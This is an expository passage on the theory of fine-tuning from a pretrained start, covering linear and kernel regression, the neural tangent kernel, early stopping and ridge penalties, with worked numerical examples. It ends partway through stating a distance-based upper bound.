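# How a pretrained starting point affects error on a new task: theory for kernel models and wide neural networks

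## Two-stage training and the quantities its theory uses

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and reusing the result on another. Usually, a model first trains on a source task with plentiful data, then gradient descent continues from the resulting weights on a target task with few examples. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Developers build most language models and many image classifiers this way. The pretrained start is the weights at the beginning of fine-tuning, together with the function they compute. The mathematical problem is to determine how much the pretrained start lowers error on the target task, and when it increases error instead.

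Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, trained models to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 2 and 3 (the source task), and then fine-tuned them on another pair, such as 5 and 6 (the target task). The images come from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel scans, so a linear model has 784 weights, one per pixel. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 2s and 3s, but the experiments used only 10 to 30 examples of the target pair. We write $n_S$ and $n_T$ for the numbers of source and target examples. With $n_T = 20$, the target data give 20 equations for 784 unknowns. The model is overparameterised, meaning that infinitely many settings of its weights fit the target examples exactly. Many of those settings predict new images badly, but fine-tuning often finds one that predicts them well.

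### Why the capacity of the model is not enough

Classical learning theory bounds the error on new data through the capacity of the model class, roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. The main tool is uniform convergence. Let $L(h)$ be the expected error of a predictor $h$ on new data and $\hat L(h)$ its average error on the training examples. A uniform convergence bound for a class $H$ is a number $\varepsilon$ such that, with high probability over the draw of the training data,

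$$\sup_{h \in H} |L(h) - \hat L(h)| \le \varepsilon .$$

The inequality holds for every predictor in $H$ at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee gets stronger as capacity falls.

The value of $\varepsilon$ does not depend on where training began. A pretrained network and a randomly initialized one with the same architecture can represent the same functions, so they share $H$ and, with equal $n_T$, get the same bound. Capacity therefore cannot show how pretraining affects error, and the bounds are also loose for large networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that stochastic gradient descent with unchanged settings fitted randomly relabelled images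 perfectly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, error on new images then rose to 90%, the rate of random guessing. A bound that holds for every data distribution must cover that case, so it cannot fall below 0.9, even though the same kind of network does well on the true labels.

One repair is to restrict $H$ to a neighbourhood of the start. For networks whose weights stay within distance $R$ of a fixed start, *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound proportional to $R$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use a probability distribution over weights, the prior, which must not depend on the training data. They grow with the divergence between the prior and the distribution after training. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) centres a Gaussian prior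 of variance $\sigma^2$ at the pretrained weights and a Gaussian of the same variance at the fine-tuned weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Bounds of this type distinguish a good start from a bad one. There is also some evidence that the divergence can be small. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) reports that the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights is highly compressible, even in a fairly large image model.

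Bounds that depend on distance from the starting point can grow with more data even as test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on MNIST from random starts and varied the number of examples $n$. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance from the start grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and two well-known bounds that contain such distances grew as $n^{0.68}$. They also constructed cases in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even when restricted to the predictors that gradient descent returns, all of which have tiny test error. The paper did not study pretrained starts, so it does not rule out useful distance bounds for fine-tuning, but it does give a good reason to analyze the training algorithm directly.

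A model with two weights shows why it helps to analyze the training algorithm and not only the model class. Suppose the model is $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the only target example has input $(1,1)$ and label 2. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits it. The gradient of the squared error always lies along $(1,1)$, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. It ends at $(1,1)$ if it starts from $(0,0)$, and at $(2.5, -0.5)$ if it starts from pretrained weights of $(3,0)$. Both results fit the example exactly, but at the new input $(1,0)$ they predict 1 and 2.5. In each case gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to its start, which is true for linear models and squared error in any number of dimensions.

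### Error, spectrum and kernels

Gradient descent repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$ with a step size $\eta$. Gradient flow, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, is the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. Most of the theory uses gradient flow because its smooth path is easier to solve for. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) that it approximates gradient descent well at reasonable step sizes.

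Suppose that target labels follow $y = \theta_T \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. Even a perfect predictor has squared error $\tau^2$. The excess risk is whatever comes on top. For fitted coefficients $\hat\theta$ and centred inputs it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x \cdot (\hat\theta - \theta_T))^2\big] = \sum_i \lambda_i \,\langle \hat\theta - \theta_T, v_i \rangle^2 ,$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the inputs and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. The list of eigenvalues is the spectrum, and it measures how much the data vary in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, a mistake of size 1 in the first coefficient costs 1 in excess risk, and the same mistake in the second costs 0.01. Plain distance between coefficient vectors misses this.

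A ridge penalty adds $\mu \|b\|^2$ to the squared training error, where $b$ is the change in the weights from the start. In the two-weight example, the pretrained start predicts 3 where the label is 2. With $\mu = 2$, each weight changes by $-0.25$, instead of $-0.5$ without the penalty, and the prediction is 2.5. As $\mu$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the one that gradient descent reaches.

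Kernel regression is ridge regression on transformed inputs. A feature map $\phi$ turns $x$ into a vector, possibly an infinite one, and the kernel is the inner product $K(x,x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. Starting from the zero function, the fitted predictor is

$$\hat f(x) = K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X) + \mu I\big)^{-1} y ,$$

with $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their labels, so the computation never needs $\phi$ itself. With one training input $x_1$, no penalty, $K(x_1,x_1)=1$ and $K(x,x_1)=0.5$, fitting a label of 1 at $x_1$ moves the prediction at $x$ to 0.5. The kernel is thus a table of how strongly fitting one input changes the prediction at another.

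Each kernel has its own measure of a function's size, the RKHS norm (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions the kernel can express). It is the length of the shortest vector of feature coefficients that produces the function. For example, if the features of a number $x$ are $x$ and $0.1x^2$, the function $x$ has norm 1, while $x^2$ needs a coefficient of 10 and has norm 10. A function with components $c_i$ along the kernel's eigenfunctions has squared norm $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, so a component of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue is small. In fine-tuning, the relevant norm is that of the residual, the target function minus the function that the pretrained start computes. The residual can have a small norm even when the target function has a large one.

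### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but for small changes it nearly is:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at $\theta_0$, one for each weight. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It governs training even without the approximation. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the chain rule gives

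$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = \sum_j K_t(x,x_j)\,\big(y_j - f_t(x_j)\big),$$

so each remaining training error pushes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the kernel. What linearisation adds is that $K_t$ stays equal to $K_0$. The equation then has an explicit solution: as Jacot and colleagues show for least squares, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, under 1% of the first error remains at $t=5$, and 95% of the second.

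Why should the kernel stay put? Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in a survey also titled *Neural Tangent Kernel*, work through a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a scalar input, $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_i a_i \sigma(w_i x)$, with all weights of order 1 at the start. Its kernel is an average over units:

$$K(x,x') = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \Big[\sigma(w_i x)\sigma(w_i x') + a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i x)\sigma'(w_i x')\,x x'\Big].$$

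The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network makes the gradient for each weight of order $1/\sqrt m$, so each weight changes by only about $1/\sqrt m$ over a fixed training time. The output still changes by an amount of order 1, because each of the $m$ units contributes a change of order $1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m$ and these changes add rather than cancel. The kernel is an average of terms that each change by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so it also changes by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any fixed depth as the widths go to infinity.

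Width is not the whole cause. In the same example without the factor $1/\sqrt m$, and with output weights that start correspondingly small, a fixed learning rate changes those weights by more than their initial size, and the kernel moves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the effect to the scale of the output. Their criterion for squared loss is that

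$$\|f_0 - y\| \cdot \frac{\|D^2 f_0\|}{\|D f_0\|^2} \ll 1 ,$$

where $f_0$ is the model's output at the start, $y$ the desired output, and $D$ and $D^2$ first and second derivatives in the weights. When it holds, training is "lazy": it follows the linearised model closely. This is the kernel regime, and a narrow model can be in it too. The first factor is the size of the residual. It follows that a pretrained start which nearly solves the target task pushes fine-tuning towards the kernel regime, provided that pretraining has not made the ratio of derivatives much worse.

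Feature learning is the other possibility: the hidden representation changes by an amount that does not vanish with width, and the kernel changes with it. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared scalings of the initial weights and learning rate. Under the NTK scaling a hidden activation moves by order $1/\sqrt m$; under the "mean-field" scaling, which makes the initial output smaller and the updates to the hidden layer larger, it moves by order 1. They proved that within a broad family of scalings every stable infinite-width limit in which the function changes at all is of one type or the other, never both. (The proof covers the tanh activation and a smoothed version of the ReLU.)

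If source training takes place in the kernel limit, it leaves the features essentially as they were at random initialization. Yang and Hu show that replacing the output layer, as is common, then gives no advantage over a random start, even when every layer is fine-tuned. If the old output layer is kept, the pretrained function survives and can still help. A pure kernel analysis can therefore describe the pretrained start as a function to be corrected, but not as a source of better features. Describing the latter requires source training that learns features, possibly followed by kernel-regime fine-tuning around the pretrained weights. How well either description fits real networks must be tested empirically.

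### Model shift and covariate shift

The source and target tasks can differ in the function to be learned, which is called model shift, in the distribution of inputs, which is called covariate shift, or in both. Training on the sale prices of a set of houses and then on the rents of the same houses is an example of model shift. If the pricing rule instead stays the same but the inputs change from city flats to farmhouses, the shift is a covariate shift. The digit example has both, since the images change and so does the linear rule that best separates them. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, study a pure model shift, in which both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution and a single number measures how similar the two target functions are.

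Covariate shift can increase error even when the function stays the same. In the earlier example, the two features have variances 1 and 0.01. If source training leaves an error of 1 in the second coefficient, it adds 0.01 to the mean squared error on source data. If the variances are swapped in the target data, the same coefficient error adds 1.

### Four kinds of result

A worst-case upper bound guarantees that the error stays below some expression for every problem that meets the assumptions. Shachaf and colleagues prove one for linear fine-tuning. With high probability over the target inputs, the risk is at most a quantity that depends on $\theta_T - \theta_S$, the target spectrum and $n_T$, where $\theta_S$ contains the true source coefficients. They did not expect the bound to be numerically accurate, so they tested whether it correlated with measured error. A smaller upper bound for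 fine-tuning than for training from scratch does not prove that fine-tuning has the smaller error, because the bound for training from scratch may be loose.

A matching lower bound shows that the upper bound is tight up to constant factors, by exhibiting problems on which the error is that large. Some lower bounds apply only to one algorithm and show that its analysis is tight. Others hold for every possible algorithm and are used to establish the minimax rate, which is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible method falls as data accumulate. For example, suppose we measure an unknown number $n$ times with Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$. The average of the measurements has expected squared error $\tau^2/n$, and no other estimator has a smaller worst-case error, so the minimax rate is $1/n$. Rates ignore constants, so a pretrained start that halves the error at every sample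 size does not change the rate.

Exact average error is a different sort of object, an equation for the typical error when the number of examples is large and the model often is too. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give such a formula for ridge regression. In its simplest case all $p$ eigenvalues equal 1, there is no penalty, $p$ exceeds $n_T$, and training starts from zero. The excess risk is then close to

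$$\Big(1 - \frac{n_T}{p}\Big)\|\theta_T\|^2 + \tau^2\,\frac{n_T}{p - n_T}.$$

With 784 weights and 20 noiseless examples, the trained model would still have 97% of the error of a model that predicts zero everywhere. Real pixels vary far less evenly than this assumes, which lowers the error. Formulas like this can show how much one starting point improves on another, but only for the data distribution they assume.

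Some of these formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. The error follows from the average of $\log Z$, where $Z$ is a sum over all settings of the weights in which those that fit the data better count for more. This average is hard to compute directly. The average of $Z^r$ is easier when $r$ is a whole number, because $Z^r$ then describes $r$ copies of the model that share one dataset. The method is to compute the average for whole numbers $r$, assume the resulting formula holds for every real $r$, and let $r$ go to zero, where $(Z^r - 1)/r$ tends to $\log Z$. In general, this extension to real $r$ is not guaranteed to be valid, and the calculation usually also assumes that the copies are interchangeable.

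The replica method has a good record in kernel regression. Karakida and Akaho start from a single-task formula that Bordelon and colleagues derived with this method. After a change of variable, the formula agrees term by term with the rigorous one in Misiakiewicz and Montanari. The theorem behind the rigorous formula assumes that features behave much like Gaussian ones. Kernel features often don't, but Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that the theorem's predictions still hold for them. Karakida and Akaho checked their own two-task formulas against trained networks 4,000 units wide, with 100 examples per task, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves.

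## How gradient descent carries the starting point into the fine-tuned model

In the two-weight example above, gradient descent ended at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. The same is true for any number of weights, so we can write the fine-tuned model and its target error in closed form.

### The projection identity

Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n_T$ rows are the target inputs, each with $d$ entries. Assume that $n_T < d$, that no input is a combination of the others, and that the labels have no noise, so $y = X\theta_T$. Assume also that source training found $\theta_S$ exactly, which linear regression can do once $n_S \ge d$. Fine-tuning starts at $\theta_S$ and repeats

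$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta X^\top (y - X\theta).$$

The update is $X^\top$ times a vector, so it is always a weighted sum of the target inputs. After any number of steps the weights have the form $\theta_S + X^\top a$, and training converges when they fit the labels. Solving $X(\theta_S + X^\top a) = y$ gives $a = (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - X\theta_S)$. With $y = X\theta_T$, the fine-tuned weights are

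$$\theta_{\mathrm{FT}} = P_\perp \theta_S + P_\parallel \theta_T, \qquad P_\parallel = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X, \qquad P_\perp = I - P_\parallel .$$

Here $P_\parallel$ projects a vector onto the span of the target inputs, and $P_\perp$ projects it onto the directions orthogonal to that span. The fine-tuned weights match the target weights within the span and the source weights in the orthogonal directions. In the digit experiment with 20 target examples, fine-tuning leaves the source weights unchanged in 764 of the 784 dimensions.

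The remaining error in the weights is $P_\perp(\theta_T - \theta_S)$. Shachaf and colleagues, who credit the identity to earlier work on linear regression, give the resulting risk:

$$R = \big\| \Sigma^{1/2} P_\perp (\theta_T - \theta_S) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the target inputs. The two tasks enter only through the difference $\theta_T - \theta_S$. A theorem about training from zero therefore becomes a theorem about fine-tuning once $\theta_T - \theta_S$ replaces $\theta_T$, and Shachaf and colleagues convert an existing bound in exactly this way. If source training was imperfect, the weights it actually produced take the place of $\theta_S$. The risk still depends on which inputs happened to be in the target sample, through $P_\perp$; high-probability bounds remove that dependence.

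### A two-dimensional example

Suppose $\theta_T = (2.4, 1.5)$, $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$, and the only target input is $(1, 0)$, so its label is 2.4. Fine-tuning sets the first weight to 2.4 and leaves the second at its pretrained value. The risk is then 0.25 times the squared error in the second weight.

| Start | Risk before fine-tuning | Weights after fine-tuning | Risk after fine-tuning |
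|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6.3225 | (2.4, 0) | 0.5625 |
| (2, 1) | 0.2225 | (2.4, 1) | 0.0625 |
| (2, −1) | 1.7225 | (2.4, −1) | 1.5625 |
| (10, 1.5) | 57.76 | (2.4, 1.5) | 0 |

Fine-tuning from $(2, 1)$ gives a ninth of the risk of training from zero. Starting from $(2, -1)$ nearly triples the risk, which is negative transfer, even though before fine-tuning $(2, -1)$ was a much better model than $(0, 0)$ and slightly closer to $\theta_T$ in Euclidean distance (2.5 against 2.8). Its advantage was in the first weight, which the target example would have corrected anyway. Conversely, the starting point in the last row is a very poor model before fine-tuning but a perfect place to start, because all of its error lies in the direction that the target data correct.

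### Kernel regression on the residual

Linear regression is kernel regression with $K(x,x') = x \cdot x'$. For any kernel that stays fixed during training, the same argument gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the function that the pretrained start computes. The second term is ordinary kernel regression from the zero function, with no penalty, on the labels $y - f_0(X)$. Those labels are the values of the residual at the target inputs. Fine-tuning learns a correction and adds it to the pretrained function.

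Suppose that $K(x_1,x_1) = 1$ and $K(x,x_1) = 0.5$, that the pretrained model predicts 3 at $x_1$ and 4 at $x$, and that the label at $x_1$ is 5. Fine-tuning adds 2 to the prediction at $x_1$ and 1 to the prediction at $x$, so the new prediction at $x$ is 5. Starting from zero instead would give a prediction of 2.5 at $x$. Where $K(x,X)$ is zero, fine-tuning doesn't change the pretrained model's prediction.

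For wide networks in the kernel regime, Karakida and Akaho also give the change in the weights, $\nabla_\theta f_0(X)^\top K(X,X)^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$, which is the smallest change that fits the target data. Single-task studies usually average out $f_0$, since a random network's output contains no information about the task, but studies of fine-tuning have to keep it.

Sun and Raskutti (2026) extend the formula to transformers, the architecture of current language models, in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*. They prove that the fine-tuned network equals the pretrained one plus a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the target inputs, up to an error that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the embedding dimension. The proof assumes that the network is very wide and that attention scores are divided by the dimension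 of the attention head. Standard transformers divide by the square root of that dimension, so the proof does not quite cover the models that people fine-tune.

Kernel methods can apply the formula directly. *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* (2022) calls this technique translation. It trains one kernel model on the source task and a second on the first model's errors on the target task, then adds the two. The paper's experiments transferred a classifier from CIFAR-10 to 19 corrupted versions of the same images. For corruptions such as fog and reduced contrast, the translated model beat all the other kernel models, by up to 11%, even though the unmodified source model did worse than the baseline kernel model. This is a milder version of the case in the last row of the table. Evidently, the target examples could correct the kind of errors the source model made.

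### Stopping before the labels fit exactly

Real labels contain noise, so a model that fits them exactly also fits the noise. Stopping training earlier fits less of the noise but also corrects less of the error in the pretrained starting point. For squared loss, this trade-off can be calculated exactly for each direction separately.

Let $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X / n_T$ be the covariance of the target sample, with eigenvalues $s_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be the component of $\theta_T - \theta_S$ along $u_i$. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the start's error along $u_i$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-t s_i}$. With label noise of variance $\tau^2$, the expected squared error of the predictions at the target inputs, measured against the noise-free labels, is

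$$\sum_i \Big[ s_i\,\delta_i^2\, e^{-2 t s_i} + \frac{\tau^2}{n_T}\big(1 - e^{-t s_i}\big)^2 \Big].$$

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derived these terms for a zero start, where $\delta_i$ is a component of $\theta_T$ itself. Subtracting the starting point gives the version here. As training continues, the first term in each direction falls from $s_i\delta_i^2$ to zero and the second rises to $\tau^2/n_T$. A model stopped early therefore fits the target data mostly in directions of high variance and stays close to its starting point in directions of low variance.

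In a problem with 20 examples, noise of variance 1 and two directions, the first direction has $s = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, and the second has $s = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The expected error at the start is 1.0025, almost all of it from the first direction. At convergence the error is 0.10, because noise contributes 0.05 in each direction. At $t = 5$ the error is only 0.052. The first direction has converged by then, while the second has barely moved from a start that was already good, so it contributes 0.0024 instead of the 0.05 it would contribute at convergence.

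For a single direction, setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop:

$$t_i = \frac{1}{s_i}\,\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{n_T\, s_i\, \delta_i^2}{\tau^2}\Big).$$

In the example, this is 3.0 for the first direction and 4.9 for the second. Halving the start's error in both directions reduces the times to 1.8 and 1.2, so a better start needs less training. Sun and Raskutti give a similar explanation for why two to five passes over the target data are typically enough for a language model. Their stopping rule depends on the noise level and the RKHS norm of the residual, and it stops training sooner when the residual is smaller or the labels are noisier.

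### What the start can and cannot change

A more general version of the split comes from a paper on neural operators, which are networks that take the inputs of a differential equation, such as its initial conditions, and predict the solution. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, pretrain such networks without any solved examples, by penalising violations of the equation itself, and then fine-tune them on solved ones. For a model with fixed features, they prove that the expected target risk after $k$ steps from a start $\theta_0$ is

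$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\theta_k) = \big\| \Sigma^{1/2} (I - \eta \hat\Sigma)^k (\theta_0 - \theta_T) \big\|^2 + V_k ,$$

where $V_k$ depends on the target inputs, the noise, the step size and the number of steps, but not on $\theta_0$. To see why, unroll the updates. The error in the weights after $k$ steps is $(I - \eta\hat\Sigma)^k(\theta_0 - \theta_T)$ plus a term proportional to the label noise. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the start is independent of the noise. As $k$ grows, $(I - \eta\hat\Sigma)^k$ approaches $P_\perp$, and the first term becomes the risk in the projection identity.

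For a fixed training schedule, pretraining can reduce only the first term, not the error from noisy target labels. Reducing the first term can allow a shorter schedule. A developer who tries several pretrained models and keeps the one that best fits the target training labels violates the independence condition, so the cross term may not vanish.

The first term also explains why error before fine-tuning poorly predicts error afterwards. Suppose for simplicity that $\Sigma$ and $\hat\Sigma$ have the same eigenvectors. Before fine-tuning, the starting point's squared error in each eigenvector direction is weighted in proportion to that direction's variance $\lambda_i$ in the target distribution. After fine-tuning, the weight is proportional to $\lambda_i(1 - \eta s_i)^{2k}$, which is tiny in directions where the target data are informative. Pretraining causes negative transfer if it increases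 the sum of the squared errors under these new weights, even if it reduces the error before fine-tuning.

Zhang and Liang measured error before and after fine-tuning on a benchmark for flow through porous rock. Adding a penalty for violated boundary conditions to the pretraining loss reduced error before fine-tuning from 0.88 to 0.45. After fine-tuning, the two versions had nearly equal errors of 0.124 and 0.123. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the version with the penalty was slightly better before fine-tuning and slightly worse after it, but with three random seeds this small reversal is only suggestive. Across the benchmarks, the gain from pretraining was generally largest when labels were scarce and shrank as labels were added, as expected from the formula. On Burgers' equation, a pretrained network with 200 labelled solutions had lower error than a randomly initialized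 one with 2,000.

With enough target data, the starting point can have no effect on the final model. If $n_T > d$ and the inputs span every direction, no $s_i$ is zero, and training to convergence gives the ordinary least-squares fit from any starting point. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* and apply their results to forecasting electricity demand. They show that after $k$ steps each coefficient, in the eigenbasis of the target data, is a weighted average of the source and target estimates. The source estimate has weight $c = (1 - \alpha\lambda)^k$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ here is the corresponding eigenvalue of $X^\top X$.

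For a model with one coefficient, their formula for the gain over the plain target fit reduces to

$$\frac{\tau_T^2}{\lambda_T}\,(2c - c^2) \;-\; c^2\Big(\frac{\tau_S^2}{\lambda_S} + \delta^2\Big).$$

The subscripts mark the noise variance and the sum of squared inputs in each task, and $\delta$ is the difference between the true coefficients. The first part is the target noise avoided, and the second is the error added by source noise and model shift. If $\tau_T^2/\lambda_T = 1$, the source is noiseless and $\delta = 2$, the gain is $2c - 5c^2$. Using the source estimate unchanged ($c = 1$) gives a gain of $-3$, but any positive $c$ below 0.4 gives a positive gain, with a maximum of 0.2 at $c = 0.2$. The added error shrinks as $c^2$ and the benefit only as $c$, so here enough fine-tuning always makes a bad starting point slightly useful. The overparameterised case has no such guarantee,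 since in the two-dimensional example no amount of training corrects the second weight.

When the model has several coefficients, the gain from fine-tuning depends on the input $x$, so fine-tuning may improve some predictions and worsen others. The best number of steps depends on the true coefficients, which are unknown. Obst and colleagues found that substituting estimates for them worked badly, and proposed a statistical test for choosing between the two models for each new input.

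### A ridge penalty centred on the pretrained weights

The ridge penalty on the change in the weights also keeps a model near its start. With a pretrained start, fine-tuning minimises

$$\|y - X\theta\|^2 + \mu \|\theta - \theta_S\|^2 .$$

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed this penalty for image classifiers under the name L2-SP, for "starting point". When gradient descent minimises the penalised loss, each step amounts to two, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes: one step on the ordinary loss and one that pulls the weights back towards the start. In linear regression the minimum has a closed form, which Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, use with an estimated source model:

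$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1}\big(X^\top y + \mu\,\theta_S\big).$$

The solution keeps a fraction $\mu/(\mu + n_T s_i)$ of the start's error along $u_i$, while early stopping keeps $e^{-t s_i}$. Both fractions are 1 in directions that the target data do not cover. Setting $\mu = n_T/t$ makes the two methods roughly comparable by changing the first fraction to $1/(1 + t s_i)$. The two fractions are then 0.91 and 0.90 at $t s_i = 0.1$, 0.50 and 0.37 at $t s_i = 1$, and 0.09 and 0.00005 at $t s_i = 10$. No choice of $\mu$ makes the two fractions agree in every direction.

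Ali and colleagues proved that, with this matching, the expected squared error in the coefficients under early stopping is at most 1.69 times that under ridge, at every $t$. For predictions on new inputs, they proved the same bound only on average over true coefficients with no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that for every linear problem in a broad class, some stopping time brings the error of gradient descent within a constant factor of ridge's. Ridge does not always match gradient descent in this way, because on some problems its error falls more slowly by a power of the sample size, even with the best-tuned penalty. A likely reason, given the fractions above, is that ridge can remove a large error in a high-variance direction only with a small $\mu$, which lets in noise elsewhere.

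These theorems assume that training starts from zero, so for fine-tuning they apply to the residual, the difference between the target function and the starting model. Wu and colleagues require the signal variance to be at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance, which is easier to satisfy when the starting model already fits most of the target function.

Linear theory offers little reason to combine early stopping with a penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that early stopping helps only when the ridge penalty is weaker than optimal, and that it then reaches about the same error as the optimal penalty. Yet the paper that introduced L2-SP found that penalty useful for convolutional networks even with early stopping. This may be because L2-SP preserves the features learned on the source task, as the paper also reports, while a linear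 model has no learned features to preserve.

### Where the identity fails

Changing the optimiser doesn't always change the final solution. Momentum adds a share of the previous update to the current one, so each update is still a sum of gradients. The weights therefore stay in the same span, and training to convergence ends at the same point. Momentum does change the filter before convergence. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022) show in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* that momentum follows ridge more closely than plain gradient descent does, with a risk at most 1.54 times that of ridge under a suitable matching.

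Stochastic gradient descent with one example per step also stays in the span, but a single pass through the data generally doesn't reach an exact fit. This can be an advantage, because the exact fit nearest to the start is not always a good target. Wu and colleagues construct noiseless problems on which full-batch gradient descent has an error of at least order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while one pass of stochastic gradient descent achieves order $(\log n)/n$.

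Adam, a common optimiser for language models, does leave the span. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so early in training all weights move by about the same amount. Suppose the input in the two-dimensional example is $(1, 0.1)$, with label 2.55, and training starts at $(2, 1)$. Gradient descent moves along $(1, 0.1)$ and ends near $(2.45, 1.04)$. An optimiser that moves both weights by the same amount ends near $(2.41, 1.41)$. Both endpoints fit the label, and the second is closer to $\theta_T$ here only because both weights had to increase to reach it.

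With logistic loss and classes that a linear rule can separate, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The updates are still sums of target inputs, so $P_\perp\theta_S$ stays the same, but its share of the weights shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the classifier separates the target classes by the widest margin, regardless of the starting point. Shachaf and colleagues remark that it is then unclear why fine-tuning helps, although in practice it often does. Part of the answer may be that the weights grow only logarithmically with training time, so training usually ends long before the starting point has lost its influence.

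The most serious failure occurs when training changes the features. The identity can fail even for a network that computes a linear function, because depth, for instance, rescales the part of $\theta_S$ that fine-tuning would otherwise leave unchanged. A simpler case is a diagonal linear network, in which each coefficient is the product of two trainable numbers, $\theta_i = a_i b_i$. Under gradient flow, $\theta_i$ moves at $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ times its speed in ordinary linear regression, so coefficients that pretraining made large adapt quickly and those near zero hardly move at first. Because this factor differs between coordinates, the update leaves the span of the inputs.

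*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies diagonal linear networks when only a few true coefficients are nonzero. In the limit it analyses, training jumps from one nearly stationary point to the next. The paper's rule for when to stop training depends on how many of the true nonzero coefficients are missing or have the wrong sign at the starting point, and on how many coefficients are nonzero there but should be zero. The Euclidean distance from $\theta_S$ to $\theta_T$ does not determine either count.

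Changes to a network's features can also do harm that a fixed-kernel theory would not predict. In one ablation, Zhang and Liang pretrained a network on only the boundary conditions of Burgers' equation, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 labelled solutions. Its relative error stayed at 0.9999, about the same as always outputting zero, while the same training from a random start reached 0.048. If pretraining had changed only the network's function and not its kernel, the labels would have corrected most of that error, so pretraining had probably damaged the gradients through which the network learns.

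## Upper bounds based on the distance between source and target

Unlike the projection identity, a bound that holds for nearly every target sample cannot depend on the particular inputs drawn. The obvious quantity to use instead is the distance between the true source and target coefficients, whose difference is $\Delta = \theta_T - \theta_S$.

### The linear bound and its two kinds of direction

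Shachaf and colleagues prove a bound of this type for noiseless labels and perfect source training. They assume independent target inputs with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Sort the eigenvalues of the target covariance from largest to smallest and choose any $k$ with $\lambda_k > 0$. Let $P_{\le k}$ project onto the top $k$ eigenvectors and $P_{>k}$ onto the rest. For every $q \ge 1$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-q}$,

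$$R \;\le\; \frac{2g^3}{\lambda_k^2}\,\|P_{\le k}\Delta\|^2 \;+\; 2g\,\|P_{>k}\Delta\|^2 ,$$

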